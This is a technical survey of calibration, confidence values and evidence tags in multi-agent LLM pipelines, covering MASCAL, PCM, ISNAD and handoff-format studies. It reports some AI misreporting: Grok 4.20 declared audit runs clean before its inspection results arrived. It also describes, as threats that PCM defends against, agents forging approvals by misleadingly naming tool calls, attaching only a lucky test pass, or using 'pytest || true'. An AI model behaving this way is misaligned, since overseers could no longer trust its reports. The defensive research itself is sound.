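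Zhu and colleagues prove that debate should on average move agents towards the correct answer if correct answers tend to carry higher confidence and agents weight each answer by its confidence. Training has to teach agents this weighting, but at one point they stopped discussing the other answers and simply gave their own. The researchers responded by rewarding phrases such as "I agree" and "skeptical", which makes agents mention each other but doesn't ensure that they weigh the confidence values. Easy questions gave agents little useful practice because the model was nearly always right with confidence 10. Training worked better on questions that it got right about half the time.

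### How MASCAL produces a confidence value

The two agents in a handoff usually answer different questions, unlike agents in a debate. In MASCAL, A's report contains the subtask, the answer, the rationale and the confidence c.

To produce c, A first answers and then writes a short analysis of what could be wrong, without changing the answer. It ends with one of two reserved tokens, H for high confidence or L for low. A program doesn't record only which token A picks. It reads the raw scores (logits) that the model assigns to the two tokens and converts their difference to a probability:

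c = σ(z_H − z_L) = 1 / (1 + e^−(z_H − z_L))

If the scores are equal, c is 0.5, and if H scores 1.39 higher, c is 0.8. The same text always gives the same c, which can take any value between 0 and 1. The report to B includes c but not the analysis behind it.

During training, each agent makes eight attempts at every question and learns from three signals:

- The task reward is 1 for a correct answer in the right format and 0 otherwise. The program subtracts the average of the eight rewards and divides by their standard deviation. If two attempts are correct, each of them gets +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. Training then makes the text of the correct attempts more likely and that of the others less likely. This signal applies only to the reasoning, the searches and the answer.
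- The confidence reward is 1 − (y − c)², again provided that the format is right. It applies only to the analysis, so it favours analyses that lead to an accurate c.
- The calibration loss adjusts c directly. It is −log c for a correct answer and −log(1 − c) for a wrong one, so a wrong answer costs 1.61 at a confidence of 0.8 but only 0.22 at 0.2. Since c is a smooth function of the two scores, the program can calculate how each of the model's parameters affects the loss. It can't do this for a number that the model writes as text.

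MASCAL's calibration loss is a logarithmic score, which in RLCR could give a model an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. MASCAL largely avoids this problem because its reward for the answer depends only on correctness and format.

### Training the receiver

Fan and colleagues split the training questions in half. They train A on the first half and then freeze its parameters. A then writes reports with confidence values on the second half, and B trains on those reports. B therefore trains on the same kinds of mistakes and doubt that it will meet in use. If A had also trained on the second half, it would probably have made fewer mistakes there than on new questions.

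B learns from the same three signals, with one addition. Most words in B's response have nothing to do with A's confidence, but a few do, such as the decision to search again. To find them, the program replaces A's confidence with a marker saying that it is unavailable and recalculates the probability of every token that B wrote. If Δ is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, the token's weight is:

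w = 1 + λ(s − s̄), where s = tanh |Δ|

Here s̄ is the average of s over the response, and λ is 0.5. Suppose B starts a search with a token that has probability 0.6 when B sees A's confidence and 0.2 when B doesn't. Then Δ is log 3 and s is 0.8. If s̄ is 0.1, the token's weight is 1.35, while a token that doesn't depend on A's confidence has a weight of 0.95. The program multiplies the task signal by this weight, so B learns more from decisions that depended on A's confidence, whether they turned out well or badly. The extra calculation lengthened training by 3 to 14 per cent.

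### Accuracy with and without a confidence value

Fan and colleagues tested the method in three arrangements, with all agents starting from Qwen3-8B. In sequential handoff, a planner splits off part of a question, and A searches once and answers that part. B can then search twice more before answering the whole question. In report fusion, two upstream agents answer the same part and B reads both reports. In answer review, A solves the whole problem and B keeps or revises the solution. The search tasks use questions that require facts from several documents, and the review tasks use logic and mathematics. The agents trained on one question set for each subject, and the table gives average accuracy over that set and two others.

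| System | Handoff | Fusion | Logic review | Math review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, trained on the task | 50.5% | 50.5% | 71.5% | 72.8% |
| Pipeline, trained on the task | 47.5% | 54.8% | 73.9% | 72.9% |
| Pipeline with calibration training, no confidence sent | 53.3% | 56.2% | 73.9% | 76.0% |
| The same, with confidence sent | 55.5% | 57.3% | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Full MASCAL, with weighted training | 59.0% | 61.5% | 76.6% | 78.7% |
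| ConfMAD | 46.8% | 48.4% | 63.4% | 52.4% |
| DMAD | 49.8% | 50.1% | 69.5% | 65.3% |

At sequential handoff, the trained pipeline without confidence values did worse than a trained single agent, and MASCAL did clearly better than both. But about half of MASCAL's 11.5-point gain over the trained pipeline came from calibration training alone, with no confidence values passed between agents. Sending the value and training the receiving agent to use it added the other 5.7 points.

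The handoff gain also varied widely between question sets. On MuSiQue, the set used for training, MASCAL scored 49.3 per cent and the single agent trained on the task scored 47.3. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the scores were 67.1 and 51.9 per cent. Fan and colleagues averaged over repeated sampling from the trained agents but don't describe repeating the training, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

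The effect on B's own calibration is clearer. In sequential handoff, the Brier score of the final answer was 0.292 when both agents had calibration training but A sent no confidence, compared with 0.212 for a single agent with calibration training. So a report of unknown reliability made it harder for B to judge its own answer. Sending the confidence reduced the score to 0.221, and weighted training reduced it to 0.195.

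The final confidence can help a user decide which answers to accept. Among the fifth of answers with the highest confidence, 86 to 97 per cent were correct, depending on the task. The confidence was less useful for correcting answers. Sending the least confident fifth of handoff answers back for another round of searching raised overall accuracy by only 0.74 percentage points, though rechecking a random fifth didn't help.

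The low scores for ConfMAD and DMAD are weak evidence of how well they work in debates, which their developers designed them for. ConfMAD also doesn't train the agents, so it is fairer to compare it with an untrained pipeline. That pipeline scored 41.5 per cent at handoff, about five points below ConfMAD, but 60.2 per cent at math review, about eight points above it.

### Hidden and random values

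To see whether B really uses the number, Fan and colleagues changed it after training and left the rest of A's report alone.

| Confidence that B receives | Handoff | Fusion | Logic review | Math review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's own value | 59.0% | 61.5% | 76.6% | 78.7% |
| Marked unavailable | 50.0% | 55.0% | 76.3% | 77.4% |
| Random | 49.3% | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.1% |

B clearly responds to the number. But the nine-point drop when the number was removed at handoff overstates how much it helps, because B had never had to work without a confidence value in training. The pipeline trained without sending confidence reached 53.3 per cent, so 5.7 points is a better estimate of what the number and the training to use it contribute.

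In answer review, hiding A's confidence from B did little harm, probably because B could check the full solution. Random values did more harm. B revised A's answers more often when A's confidence was low, so a random low value could lead B to change a correct solution. In the search tasks, B searched more when A's confidence was low.

Another experiment suggests that B needs calibration training of its own. When Fan and colleagues removed the calibration loss from B's training only, accuracy in report fusion was 51.8 per cent, below the 54.8 per cent of the pipeline that sends no confidence. They conclude that an uncalibrated signal can mislead B more than no signal, but the values B received from upstream were still calibrated. The random values in math review are better evidence that a bad signal does harm, since accuracy was more than four points lower with them than with no value.

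Replacing MASCAL's two-token readout with a written number also lowered the upstream agent's AUROC, from 0.87 to 0.65 on MuSiQue, from 0.90 to 0.75 on mathematics and from 0.75 to 0.50 (chance) on logic. Handoff accuracy fell to 50.0 per cent. This fits the finding that written numbers cluster on a few values. Written confidence doesn't always do this badly, though, as RLCR's AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA shows.

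### Chains with two and three handoffs

Fan and colleagues also tested whether calibration holds over longer chains. They took the agents trained on two-step (two-hop) questions and gave them MuSiQue questions that require three or four steps, and therefore two or three handoffs. The Brier score of the final answer stayed close to its single-handoff level, and they conclude that the agents' calibration transfers to longer chains.

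The Brier score depends on the base rate p, the fraction of answers that are correct. If nearly all answers are wrong, an agent can get a low (good) score by always stating a low confidence. The right baseline is therefore p(1 − p), the score an agent would get by always stating p.

| Final answer | 3-hop questions | 4-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.9% | 20.2% |
| Brier score, MASCAL | 0.190 | 0.174 |
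| Brier score, always stating the base rate | 0.235 | 0.161 |
| Brier score, pipeline trained only on the task | 0.521 | 0.674 |
| AUROC, MASCAL | 0.77 | 0.76 |

With three hops, MASCAL's confidence values are more accurate than the base rate, but with four they are less accurate than assigning the base rate of 0.20 to every answer.

The four-hop values still help separate correct from wrong answers, since their AUROC of 0.76 is well above chance. But in Murphy's decomposition, their miscalibration raises the Brier score by 0.013 more than this separation lowers it. The values are probably too high, since the agents trained on easier questions, though the paper doesn't report the direction of the error.

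A simple example shows how much a correction could recover. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are correct, and the agent gives high confidence to 15 of them and to 19 of the 80 wrong ones. Its AUROC is 0.76. If an engineer relabels the high value as 15/34, or 0.44, and the low value as 5/66, or 0.08, the Brier score becomes 0.13, well below the base rate's 0.161.

The base rate is also a demanding comparison, because finding out that only 20 per cent of four-hop answers are correct requires checking a sample of them. A developer who assumed that accuracy would stay at its two-hop level of 49 per cent and gave every answer that probability would score about 0.25. MASCAL did much better than that without any four-hop training, so its confidence fell as the questions got harder, but not accurately enough. These figures describe only the last agent. Fan and colleagues don't report how well calibrated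 the intermediate values were, so we can't tell where in the chain calibration deteriorated.

### Pairing a receiver with a different sender

In the tests, B worked with the same frozen A whose reports it had trained on, so it is hard to tell whether B benefits from calibration or only from discrimination. Suppose A always said 0.9 when it should say 0.6, and 0.5 when it should say 0.2. With enough practice, B could learn what A's numbers mean and act on them as well as if they were calibrated. Calibration matters most when B works with an unfamiliar sender, whose 0.9 it can only take at face value. A direct test would be to train B with one sender and then connect it to another, ideally based on a different model.

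There appears to be no published test of this training with agents built on different models. Fan and colleagues leave pipelines that mix model families to future work. They repeated the handoff experiment with smaller Qwen3 models and found gains over the task-trained pipeline of 6.8 points with 1.7 billion parameters and 10.2 points with 4 billion, but each pipeline used only one model. ConfMAD mixes models but trains none of them. Huang and colleagues, who also used panels of different models, describe calibration for such groups as underexplored and note that different models may use different confidence scales.

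Tests of pairs of different models without confidence values suggest that a receiver would need the number to help it decide when to keep its own answer. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, gave reports, mostly from GPT-4o-mini, to five receivers, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5. The receivers had their own evidence and answered 2,667 questions correctly without a report. With a report, they got 297 of these wrong (11 per cent), and the rate reached 32 per cent in the worst combination of receiver and task. In 77 of the 82 cases that the researchers examined, the receiver had adopted the sender's wrong answer. Telling receivers to give priority to their own evidence didn't help.

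The system could use confidence values to decide which reports to withhold, but the values would have to be quite accurate. On BIRD, a test of writing database queries, withholding a wrong report raised the receiver's accuracy by 10.9 points on average, while withholding a correct one lowered it by about 21. Withholding therefore raises accuracy overall only if at least 66 per cent of the withheld reports are wrong. As a rough rule, the system should withhold a report when the sender's calibrated confidence is below 0.34. On 2WikiMultihopQA, Gong and colleagues put the break-even point at 94 per cent, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.06, though this estimate rests on only 16 wrong reports. If a sender reported 0.5 when its calibrated confidence was 0.2, the system would let through reports it should withhold on BIRD, even if the sender ranked its answers perfectly.

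MASCAL also requires known correct answers, because its training compares them with A's answer to the subtask and B's final answer. A developer could train A on certificates with known temperature ratings. For B's conclusion that a pump suits a site, someone would have to record how many installed pumps worked, and C's recommendation may have no single correct answer. The developer also needs access to the model's parameters to train it and to its token scores to read c, so the method is mainly an option for models with open weights.

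## Evidence grades and tags for verified and inferred claims

Labels for evidence status avoid some of these requirements. An agent needs no special training to write that it read the pump's rating from a blurred scan, and a program can check some of these statements without knowing the true rating. But the labels are useful only if all the agents apply them the same way.

### Five tags and a test for each

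Ma and colleagues list "reported", "inferred", "assumed", "model-generated" and "document-verified" as labels that can disappear when information passes between agents. In their example, a customer claims that an integration is certified, and it is later recorded simply as certified. The following five tags make similar distinctions, and each has a test that a second agent or a person could apply.

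| Tag | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Observed | The claim only restates what a tool or sensor returned during the run |
| Verified | Someone ran a check that would probably have come out differently if the claim were false |
| Reported by a source | A named document, person or agent states the claim, and the receiver can find the statement |
| Inferred | The claim follows from other claims, which the agent can list |
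| Assumed | The agent relies on the claim but can't name any of the above |

Under these tests, a fact that a model recalls from training counts as assumed, because the model can't point to where it learned it. The tags apply to the pump as follows:

| Claim | Tag | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The image reader returned "60 °C" | Observed | The claim repeats the tool's output |
| The pump's rating is 60 °C | Reported by a source | The certificate says so, as far as A can read it |
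| The seal is nitrile rubber | Verified | A chemical test indicated nitrile |
| The pump has a thermal cut-out switch | Inferred | A combined the serial number with the maker's records |
| The site stays below 55 °C | Assumed | B has no temperature data for the site |
| The pump suits the site | Inferred | B compared the rating with the assumed site temperature |

The first two claims differ only slightly in wording, but an agent that tags the second one "observed" ignores the chance that the reader mistook a digit or that the certificate is wrong. Even a "verified" claim about the seal isn't certain, because the chemical test is sometimes wrong, so the tag has to name the check.

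### What four human grading schemes would add

Doctors, intelligence analysts and climate scientists already grade evidence for readers who can't examine all of it themselves.

Medical guideline panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low certainty. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Panels lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecision or publication bias, and can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect. They rate the strength of their recommendation separately. GRADE is designed for estimates from many studies rather than single readings, but A could also give a reason for each reduction. If A reports that it lowered its grade because the scan is blurred, B knows that a sharper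 copy could restore it.

The Admiralty code, which NATO intelligence services use, rates the reliability of the source with a letter from A to F and the credibility of the information with a number from 1 to 6. F and 6 mean that the assessor can't judge. With separate ratings, an analyst can record that a reliable source has reported something doubtful. But the code has only one letter for the source, so it can't separately rate the maker, whoever scanned the certificate, and agent A, all of whom passed along the pump's rating.

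The US intelligence community's Directive 203 (2015) separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the judgement. It defines likelihood terms as percentage ranges, such as 55 to 80 per cent for "likely" and 80 to 95 per cent for "very likely". Confidence concerns the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. They must also distinguish source information from their own assumptions and judgements, much as the five tags do.

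The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) issued similar guidance to its authors in 2010. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, and use both ratings to choose one of five confidence levels. They normally state a likelihood only when confidence is high or very high. In both documents, A's 0.8 would be a likelihood, and "confidence" means something closer to an evidence grade.

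A's message about the rating might look like this under each scheme:

| Scheme | Message |
|---|---|
| GRADE | Moderate certainty, lowered one level because the scan is blurred |
| Admiralty code | B2 (usually reliable source, probably true information) |
| Directive 203 | The rating is very likely 60 °C. Confidence in this judgement is low because it rests on one blurred scan. |
| IPCC | Limited evidence, with no second reading to compare |

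The IPCC defines "likely" as 66 to 100 per cent, but a receiver can't know that an agent means this range unless the agent names the scheme. A's 0.8 falls exactly on the border between two of the directive's terms, so B would learn more from the number than from either term. None of the four ratings identifies the file that A read, so B would still need a reference to find it.

### Provenance records and typed claims

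W3C PROV, a 2013 standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, provides a vocabulary for such references. It describes entities (such as a file or a claim), activities (such as reading a file) and agents (people or programs). A PROV record could show that A's claim was derived from a particular scan and generated by a reading step that A carried out. Raja (2026) notes in *Grading the Narrators* that PROV defines the structure of provenance but not how to compute trust from it. B could use the record to find the scan, but the record wouldn't include the blur unless someone added it.

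In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) build graphs of this kind from recorded agent sessions. Links connect each claim to the actions, files and checks that support it, so a reviewer can trace the claim back to them. They demonstrate the method on examples from data analysis and coding.

In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) put similar information in the message itself, attaching a support status, source, evidence and transmission history to each claim. They tested this on claims that the available Wikipedia evidence neither supports nor contradicts, passing each one through five agents. The agents kept most of these fields, but the framework doesn't check any claims. The instructions asked every agent for a "verified summary", although none of them could verify anything. An agent could easily have copied "verified" from its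 instructions into its report.

Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, goes further and links each type of claim to a type of check. The four types come from classical Indian theories of knowledge:

| Claim type | What the claim rests on | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | An observation or structured record | Fetch the record and compare the value |
| Citation | An authoritative source | Fetch the source and check the quotation |
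| Inference | Earlier claims | Repeat the inference |
| Analogy | A similar known case | Recompute the similarity |

Each check returns "verified", "rejected" or "unverifiable". Checks on measurements and citations always give the same result for the same claim and source. Checks on inferences and analogies may use a language model, which can return a different verdict the second time. When a model is used, the record preserves the inputs and the verdict, so an auditor can at least compare a new verdict with the old one.

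A "verified" result can mean very little. If an analogy doesn't state how similar the two cases are, the check succeeds whenever the program can compute a similarity, even a low one. Kadaboina recommends that regulated users reject analogies verified this way. The protocol also can't stop an attacker from inventing a document and citing it correctly. It verifies only the record of a decision, so it can check whether a quoted lab value matches the patient's file, but not whether the diagnosis is correct.

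Neither of the two main agent protocols has a standard way to send evidence status. Kadaboina stated in May 2026 that Agent2Agent (A2A) and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting models to tools, both lack a vocabulary for describing the evidence behind an output. The versions published in 2025 also have no standard field for confidence. MCP lets a server attach a priority between 0 and 1 to a piece of content, but this rates the content's importance, and an agent could mistake it for a probability. Developers can add their own fields to both protocols through extensions such as Pramāṇa, but software that doesn't support an extension ignores its fields.

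### Tags from the agent and tags from a log

In most of these proposals, the agent chooses its own tag, so the tag can be as wrong as the claim. In one of the existing records that Ma and colleagues audited, a program gave arbitrary scores to the options in a multiple-choice question, which decided the answer in advance. The final agent then described the result as free of assumed values.

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes a protocol in which software decides a claim's status from a log of what happened. An agent's tool calls first go to a separate program, the signer, which records them in a log that the agent can't write to. For important calls, another trusted program runs the tool and reports the result directly to the signer. If the agent runs the tool, the log marks the result as the agent's own report. When the agent sends a claim, it attaches the relevant log entries, and the receiver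 uses cryptographic signatures to check that they are genuine.

The receiver's software then gives each claim one of three results:

- Proven: an entry written by a party other than the agent says what the claim says.
- Unproven: the agent supplied no evidence, or the evidence is only its own report or shows less than it claims.
- Failed: the claim is badly formed, its evidence doesn't check out, or no entry supports it.

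PCM covers four kinds of claim: that tests passed, that a person approved something, that the agent reached a web host, and that it wrote a file. Even these simple claims need careful rules, because an agent chooses the names of its own calls. It could name a request to read a file "refund-81-approved", get a person to approve that request, and then claim that the person approved the refund. PCM therefore looks up what the approved call did. It can also check that the approval fits the present request, which might be for a $50 refund when the person approved only $5.

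Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages, of which 712 contained a falsehood. PCM accepted ten of these, marked 76 as unproven and rejected 626. Plain A2A, which has no such check, accepted all 712. PCM marked all 72 claims that rested only on the agent's own report as unproven. But Ghosh designed both PCM and the test, and added the rule about matching approvals to requests after the test exposed the problem. The 1.4 per cent error rate therefore doesn't show how PCM would handle falsehoods that its designer didn't anticipate.

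A log can support all five tags to some extent, but each leaves a question that the log can't answer:

| Tag | What a log can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | The tool returned this text | Whether the tool read the scan correctly |
| Verified | The check ran and succeeded | Whether the check really tests the claim |
| Reported by a source | The quoted words are in the source | Whether the source is right |
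| Inferred | The premises are on record | Whether the conclusion follows |
| Assumed | No entry supports the claim | Whether there is support outside the log |

The log can therefore prove that A's image reader returned "60 °C" but not that the first digit is a 6. In PCM, the sender also decides which log entries to attach, and Ghosh acknowledges that the protocol can't prove that something didn't happen. An agent could run an unreliable test five times and attach only the one success. To rule this out, the receiver would need access to the full log.

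Assigned tags also require the receiver to trust the signer instead of the agent. Anyone who controls the signer can make false claims look proven, so it has to run where the agents can't access it. Xia and colleagues distinguish the actor whose uncertainty a statement expresses from the component that computed that uncertainty. A receiver needs the same distinction for tags, because "verified" means more from an independent program than from the agent that made the claim.

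### When a verified claim is wrong

A faulty tool can produce a false claim with an accurate record. Suppose the reagent in the seal test has expired and now indicates nitrile for every material. The log shows that the test ran and indicated nitrile, but the result no longer depends on the seal. A's confidence should return from 0.8 to 0.5, the share of these pumps that have nitrile seals. If the tag names the reagent's batch, an engineer who discovers the fault can find every claim that relied on that batch.

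Software tests can have the same defect. The command "pytest || true" runs tests and reports success whether or not they pass. PCM rejects any claim based on such a command, even if a trusted program ran it. Some test programs also report success when told to run no tests, and PCM can't detect every such case. Ghosh tells receivers to decide for themselves which test commands to accept.

A claim can also become false after someone has verified it. All ten false claims that PCM accepted were of this kind. In each case, the tests passed, then failed after a code change, and the agent cited the earlier pass. PCM proves only that an event happened, so a receiver that needs to know the current state has to ask for a new check or limit how old a record may be.

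A tag can reveal some changes by identifying the exact version that someone checked. Pramāṇa stores a digital fingerprint of each cited source and requires the verifier to reject the citation if the source no longer matches. For the pump, this would detect a revised certificate but miss a mechanic replacing the nitrile seal with a different one, because the certificate would stay the same. A "verified" tag should therefore include the date of the check and the object checked, and the receiver has to judge how quickly such facts change.

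### Tags for conclusions

Suppose the maker confirms the rating of 60 °C, so that this claim is now verified. B still only assumes that the site stays below 55 °C, and it concludes that the pump suits the site. The conclusion rests on one verified premise and one assumed premise, and there are several ways to tag it:

| Rule | Tag for the conclusion | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Use the tag of the weakest premise | Assumed | Doesn't show that B reasoned from a verified rating |
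| Use the tag of the last step | Inferred | Hides the assumption |
| Use the last step and list the unverified premises | Inferred, assuming the site stays below 55 °C | The list grows with each step |

The third rule is the most useful to C because it shows that someone should measure the site's temperature. After many steps, the list may become too long to send in full, so B could send a reference to it and name only the premises that would change the conclusion if they were false.

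The weakest-premise rule is simpler and has precedents. GRADE panels, for example, rate the overall certainty of a recommendation's evidence by the lowest rating among the outcomes critical to the decision. The rule works only with ranked labels. Evidence grades are ranked, but the five tags aren't, because an inference from two solid measurements may deserve more trust than a report from a careless source, while another inference may deserve less.

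Even with grades, rating a conclusion by its weakest premise can make it look too strong. If a conclusion needs ten independent premises, each with a probability of 0.9, the chance that all ten are true is only about 0.35. The rule would still give the conclusion 0.9, which is the upper limit and applies only if the premises are all false in the same cases.

It can also make a conclusion look too weak. If the pump would suit the site at any rating the maker offers, doubt about the rating shouldn't lower the conclusion's grade. Nor should it if someone installs the pump and finds that it works, because that check verifies the conclusion directly, whatever the status of the premises.

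Raja's method, ISNAD, applies the weakest-link idea to every person or system that handled a claim. It adapts the way Islamic scholars judge reports about the Prophet Muhammad by the chain of people who passed them on. ISNAD grades every source, program and model version as reliable, acceptable, weak or rejected, separately for each subject. A claim takes the lowest grade in its chain, and a chain with a missing step can't be graded above weak. When a developer updates a model, the model loses its grade until someone evaluates it again. ISNAD also checks the claim's content against information it already holds, then uses both results to release the claim, hold it for review or isolate it. Like the Admiralty code, ISNAD assesses the source and the information separately, but it rates the whole chain.

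ISNAD makes an exception for steps that can repair an error. A summary can't restore what an extraction program dropped, but a capable model might recognise and correct a misread digit. ISNAD lets such a model raise the claim's grade if other evidence supports the correction, but not above the model's own grade.

In a test on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, ISNAD isolated every claim that had passed through a rejected handler. This shows that the software applies its rule, but not that the rule separates true claims from false ones. The procedure for learning grades from audits recovered the grades of three of the four handlers, but missed the one with the most faults because it appeared too rarely in the sample. The content checker couldn't judge most ordinary text. In a comparison with a baseline, Raja couldn't get the system to release more than 4.8 per cent of claims.

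ISNAD also allows independent chains to raise a claim's grade if they share no handler and at least one meets a minimum grade on its own. This rule helps when agents cite each other. Suppose A reports a rating of 60 °C and names B as its source, while B names A. The two chains share both agents, so neither can support the other, even though each claim passes a simple test for "reported by a source" and a program that only compares quotations would find both citations accurate. A program can detect the loop by following the references to look for a tool result or an outside document. If it finds only the two agents, the rating is an assumption.

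Dates can make circular citation harder to notice. If agent A cites agent B's message from Tuesday, and that message cites A's from Monday, the references lead back to A's first message. The later messages add no evidence, so the claim should keep the status it had on Monday.

Separate references rule out the most obvious double counting, but chains with no shared handler can still have correlated errors, as in the panels that Huang and colleagues studied. So the receiver still has to estimate how much evidence the second chain adds.

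### Citations that don't support the claim

Ma and colleagues tested how a required report format affects citations. They gave an auditing agent the records of 100 workflow runs and asked it to report failures. In 44 of the runs, the failure that the workflow was designed to expose had occurred. The format required the agent to state where each failure arose, how it spread and what effect it had, and to cite steps in the record. A comparison agent received a short prompt and answered in free text.

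A citation resolved if it identified an existing step, gave a consistent reference to the interaction and quoted the record word for word. The last column counts findings whose citations all resolved.

| Auditing model | Format | Known failures reported | Findings whose citations resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Required | 44/44 | 80/81 (99%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Required | 44/44 | 83/85 (98%) |
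| Kimi K2.6 | Required | 41/44 | 70/73 (96%) |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | Required | 18/44 | 21/28 (75%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Free text | 43/44 | 42/87 (48%) |

Free text hardly affected how many known failures GPT-5.6 Sol found. The model reported all 44, but a program missed one because of an unusual heading. Free text mainly made the evidence harder to locate. The free-text findings contained plenty of quotations, but 45 had citations that didn't resolve, and 41 of those didn't tie their evidence to an identifiable step.

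Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the whole set of reporting requirements. The free-text agent had no schema, no special tools for searching the record and no program to check its report before submission, so the comparison can't show how much the format alone contributed. An agent that can test its citations before submitting them should have few that don't resolve.

A correct format also doesn't show that the agent did the work. Grok 4.20 produced a valid report for 97 of the 100 runs but found fewer than half of the known failures. Its logs show that it issued commands to inspect the record, then declared runs free of problems before the results arrived.

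A resolvable citation shows that the quoted words exist, but they may not support the claim. For example, A could cite the certificate's "60 °C" line for the pump's operating rating, and a program could confirm the quotation even if that line gives the maximum storage temperature. The cited words could also come from a report that someone later corrected, or from an agent that was only guessing.

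Ma and colleagues therefore assess separately whether the cited steps establish the failure. GPT-5.6 Sol made 37 findings in the required format on runs without the target failure, and GPT-5 mini judged all of them supported. This is encouraging, but the reviewer was also a language model and didn't review the free-text findings. In a later audit of 100 new runs, the researchers themselves examined 30 findings of unexpected problems and judged that two didn't establish any material effect. A program can check almost instantly whether a quotation exists, but someone still has to read the source to see whether the quotation supports the claim.

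## Whether structured fields survive better than prose

Suppose A reports the pump's rating with a confidence of 0.8, the tag "reported by a source" and a reference to the blurred certificate. A could put these in structured fields or write them in a sentence. Developers often prefer fields because a program can read them and reject a message that leaves one out. Whether fields also convey A's doubt to C more reliably than prose depends on what we mean by "survive".

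### Presence, accuracy and use

A's doubt can help C only if three conditions hold:

- Presence: the message that reaches C still contains the field or the hedge.
- Accuracy: the content is still true of the claim it is attached to.
- Use: C acts on it, for example by rereading the certificate.

Each condition can fail while the others hold. B might leave out the 0.8, or keep it but attach it to the whole report, so that C can't tell whether it applies to the rating or to the recommendation. Xia and colleagues call this second failure "structural flattening", meaning that the value remains but the message no longer shows what it qualifies. Or C might receive the right value for the right claim and recommend the pump without rereading anything.

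A required field guarantees only that a value is present. In the discount workflow, for example, the database always had a status, but the status was often false. Testing accuracy means comparing the content with the source. To find out whether the receiver uses the field, someone has to change only that field and see whether the receiver behaves differently.

### Fields that software copies and fields that models rewrite

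The same JSON message can reach agent C in two ways. A program can store agent A's fields and insert them unchanged into C's input, so agent B cannot alter them. Or B can read A's fields and write a new message with its own fields, in which case A's confidence value of 0.8 reaches C only if B reproduces it.

Copying a confidence value preserves it but doesn't make it accurate. A may have stated the wrong confidence, and a correct value can become outdated. If B finds a sharp copy of the certificate and confirms the rating, the copied 0.8 is too low. B should then add a new record about the same claim instead of overwriting A's, so that C can see what changed and why.

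Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, measured what happens when models repeatedly rewrite a message. Each message started as a brief with twelve invented facts, such as an owner's name, a deadline, a budget and a prohibition. Six agents in turn received only the previous message and had to reissue all of it in the same format. Zeng compared five formats: free prose, prose with an instruction to keep every fact and copy names and numbers exactly, JSON with six fixed keys, subject-predicate-object lines, and key-value lines.

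When DeepSeek-V4-Flash relayed the messages, the format hardly mattered. After six handoffs in any format, a reader could still answer at least 97.3 per cent of the questions about the facts. The format mattered a great deal with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model. The table shows the share of facts whose exact wording was still in the message.

| Format | After one handoff | After six | Points lost in between |
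|---|---|---|---|
| Prose with an instruction | 94.7% | 81.5% | 13.2 |
| JSON with fixed keys | 84.2% | 80.0% | 4.2 |
| Free prose | 87.3% | 70.7% | 16.6 |
| Subject, predicate, object | 83.0% | 64.5% | 18.5 |
| Key and value | 72.5% | 59.3% | 13.2 |

The small model lost many facts when it first converted the brief to JSON, but few after that. Zeng suggests that fixed keys help because they give every fact a set place. In the key-and-value format, the model could invent its own keys, and it lost about three times as much during the later handoffs as it did with JSON. But only JSON had fixed keys, so its advantage could also come from the model's familiarity with the format. Prose with an instruction still preserved slightly more than JSON after six handoffs.

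Zeng also tested whether errors persist, using a program to replace the owner's name with a wrong one after the third handoff between small models. Three handoffs later, the wrong name was still there in 83 to 100 per cent of chains, depending on the format, and in 97 per cent of the JSON chains. Correct names lasted about as well. If B wrote 0.9 instead of 0.8, the error would likewise probably reach C.

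The facts included numbers but no confidence values or hedges, so a confidence field might fare differently. Every agent also had instructions to pass on the complete message, whereas agents in most pipelines summarise and so leave something out.

### Hedges and other caveats in summaries

*Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents leave out of handoffs. Its test set, BOUND-HANDOFF, contains 36 short invented transcripts from seven kinds of office work, including scheduling, human resources and medical administration. Each transcript mixes facts that the next agent needs with private information and "boundary markers", which are phrases that limit how the agent may use what it reads. Of the 72 markers, 24 restrict who may learn something, 24 forbid a particular disclosure, 14 are hedges such as "probably" or "not confirmed", and 10 state that someone shared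 the information privately.

Three models wrote a handoff for every transcript in each of five formats:

- an open summary in free text
- a short summary in free text
- a free-text summary with an instruction to keep the markers
- a template with separate sections for task facts and local context
- a schema with typed fields for facts, markers and context

The models wrote the content in every format, so filling in the schema also meant rewriting rather than copying. Another model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, scored each marker 1 if the handoff preserved it, 0.75 if it paraphrased it, 0.35 if it weakened it and 0 if it left it out. Its verdicts matched human labels on 92 per cent of a sample of 100 items. The table gives the average marker scores.

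| Format | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open summary | 0.976 | 0.781 | 0.939 |
| Short summary | 0.916 | 0.885 | 0.894 |
| Summary with instruction | 0.959 | 0.949 | 0.956 |
| Sectioned template | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.941 |
| Typed schema | 0.938 | 0.834 | 0.847 |

The schema scored below the template with all three models, and it beat the open summary only with DeepSeek-R1-32B. Lack of space can't explain this, because GPT-5-mini's schema handoffs were on average 8.5 times as long as the transcripts and about twice as long as its template handoffs. Scores for task facts were at least 0.958 in every format.

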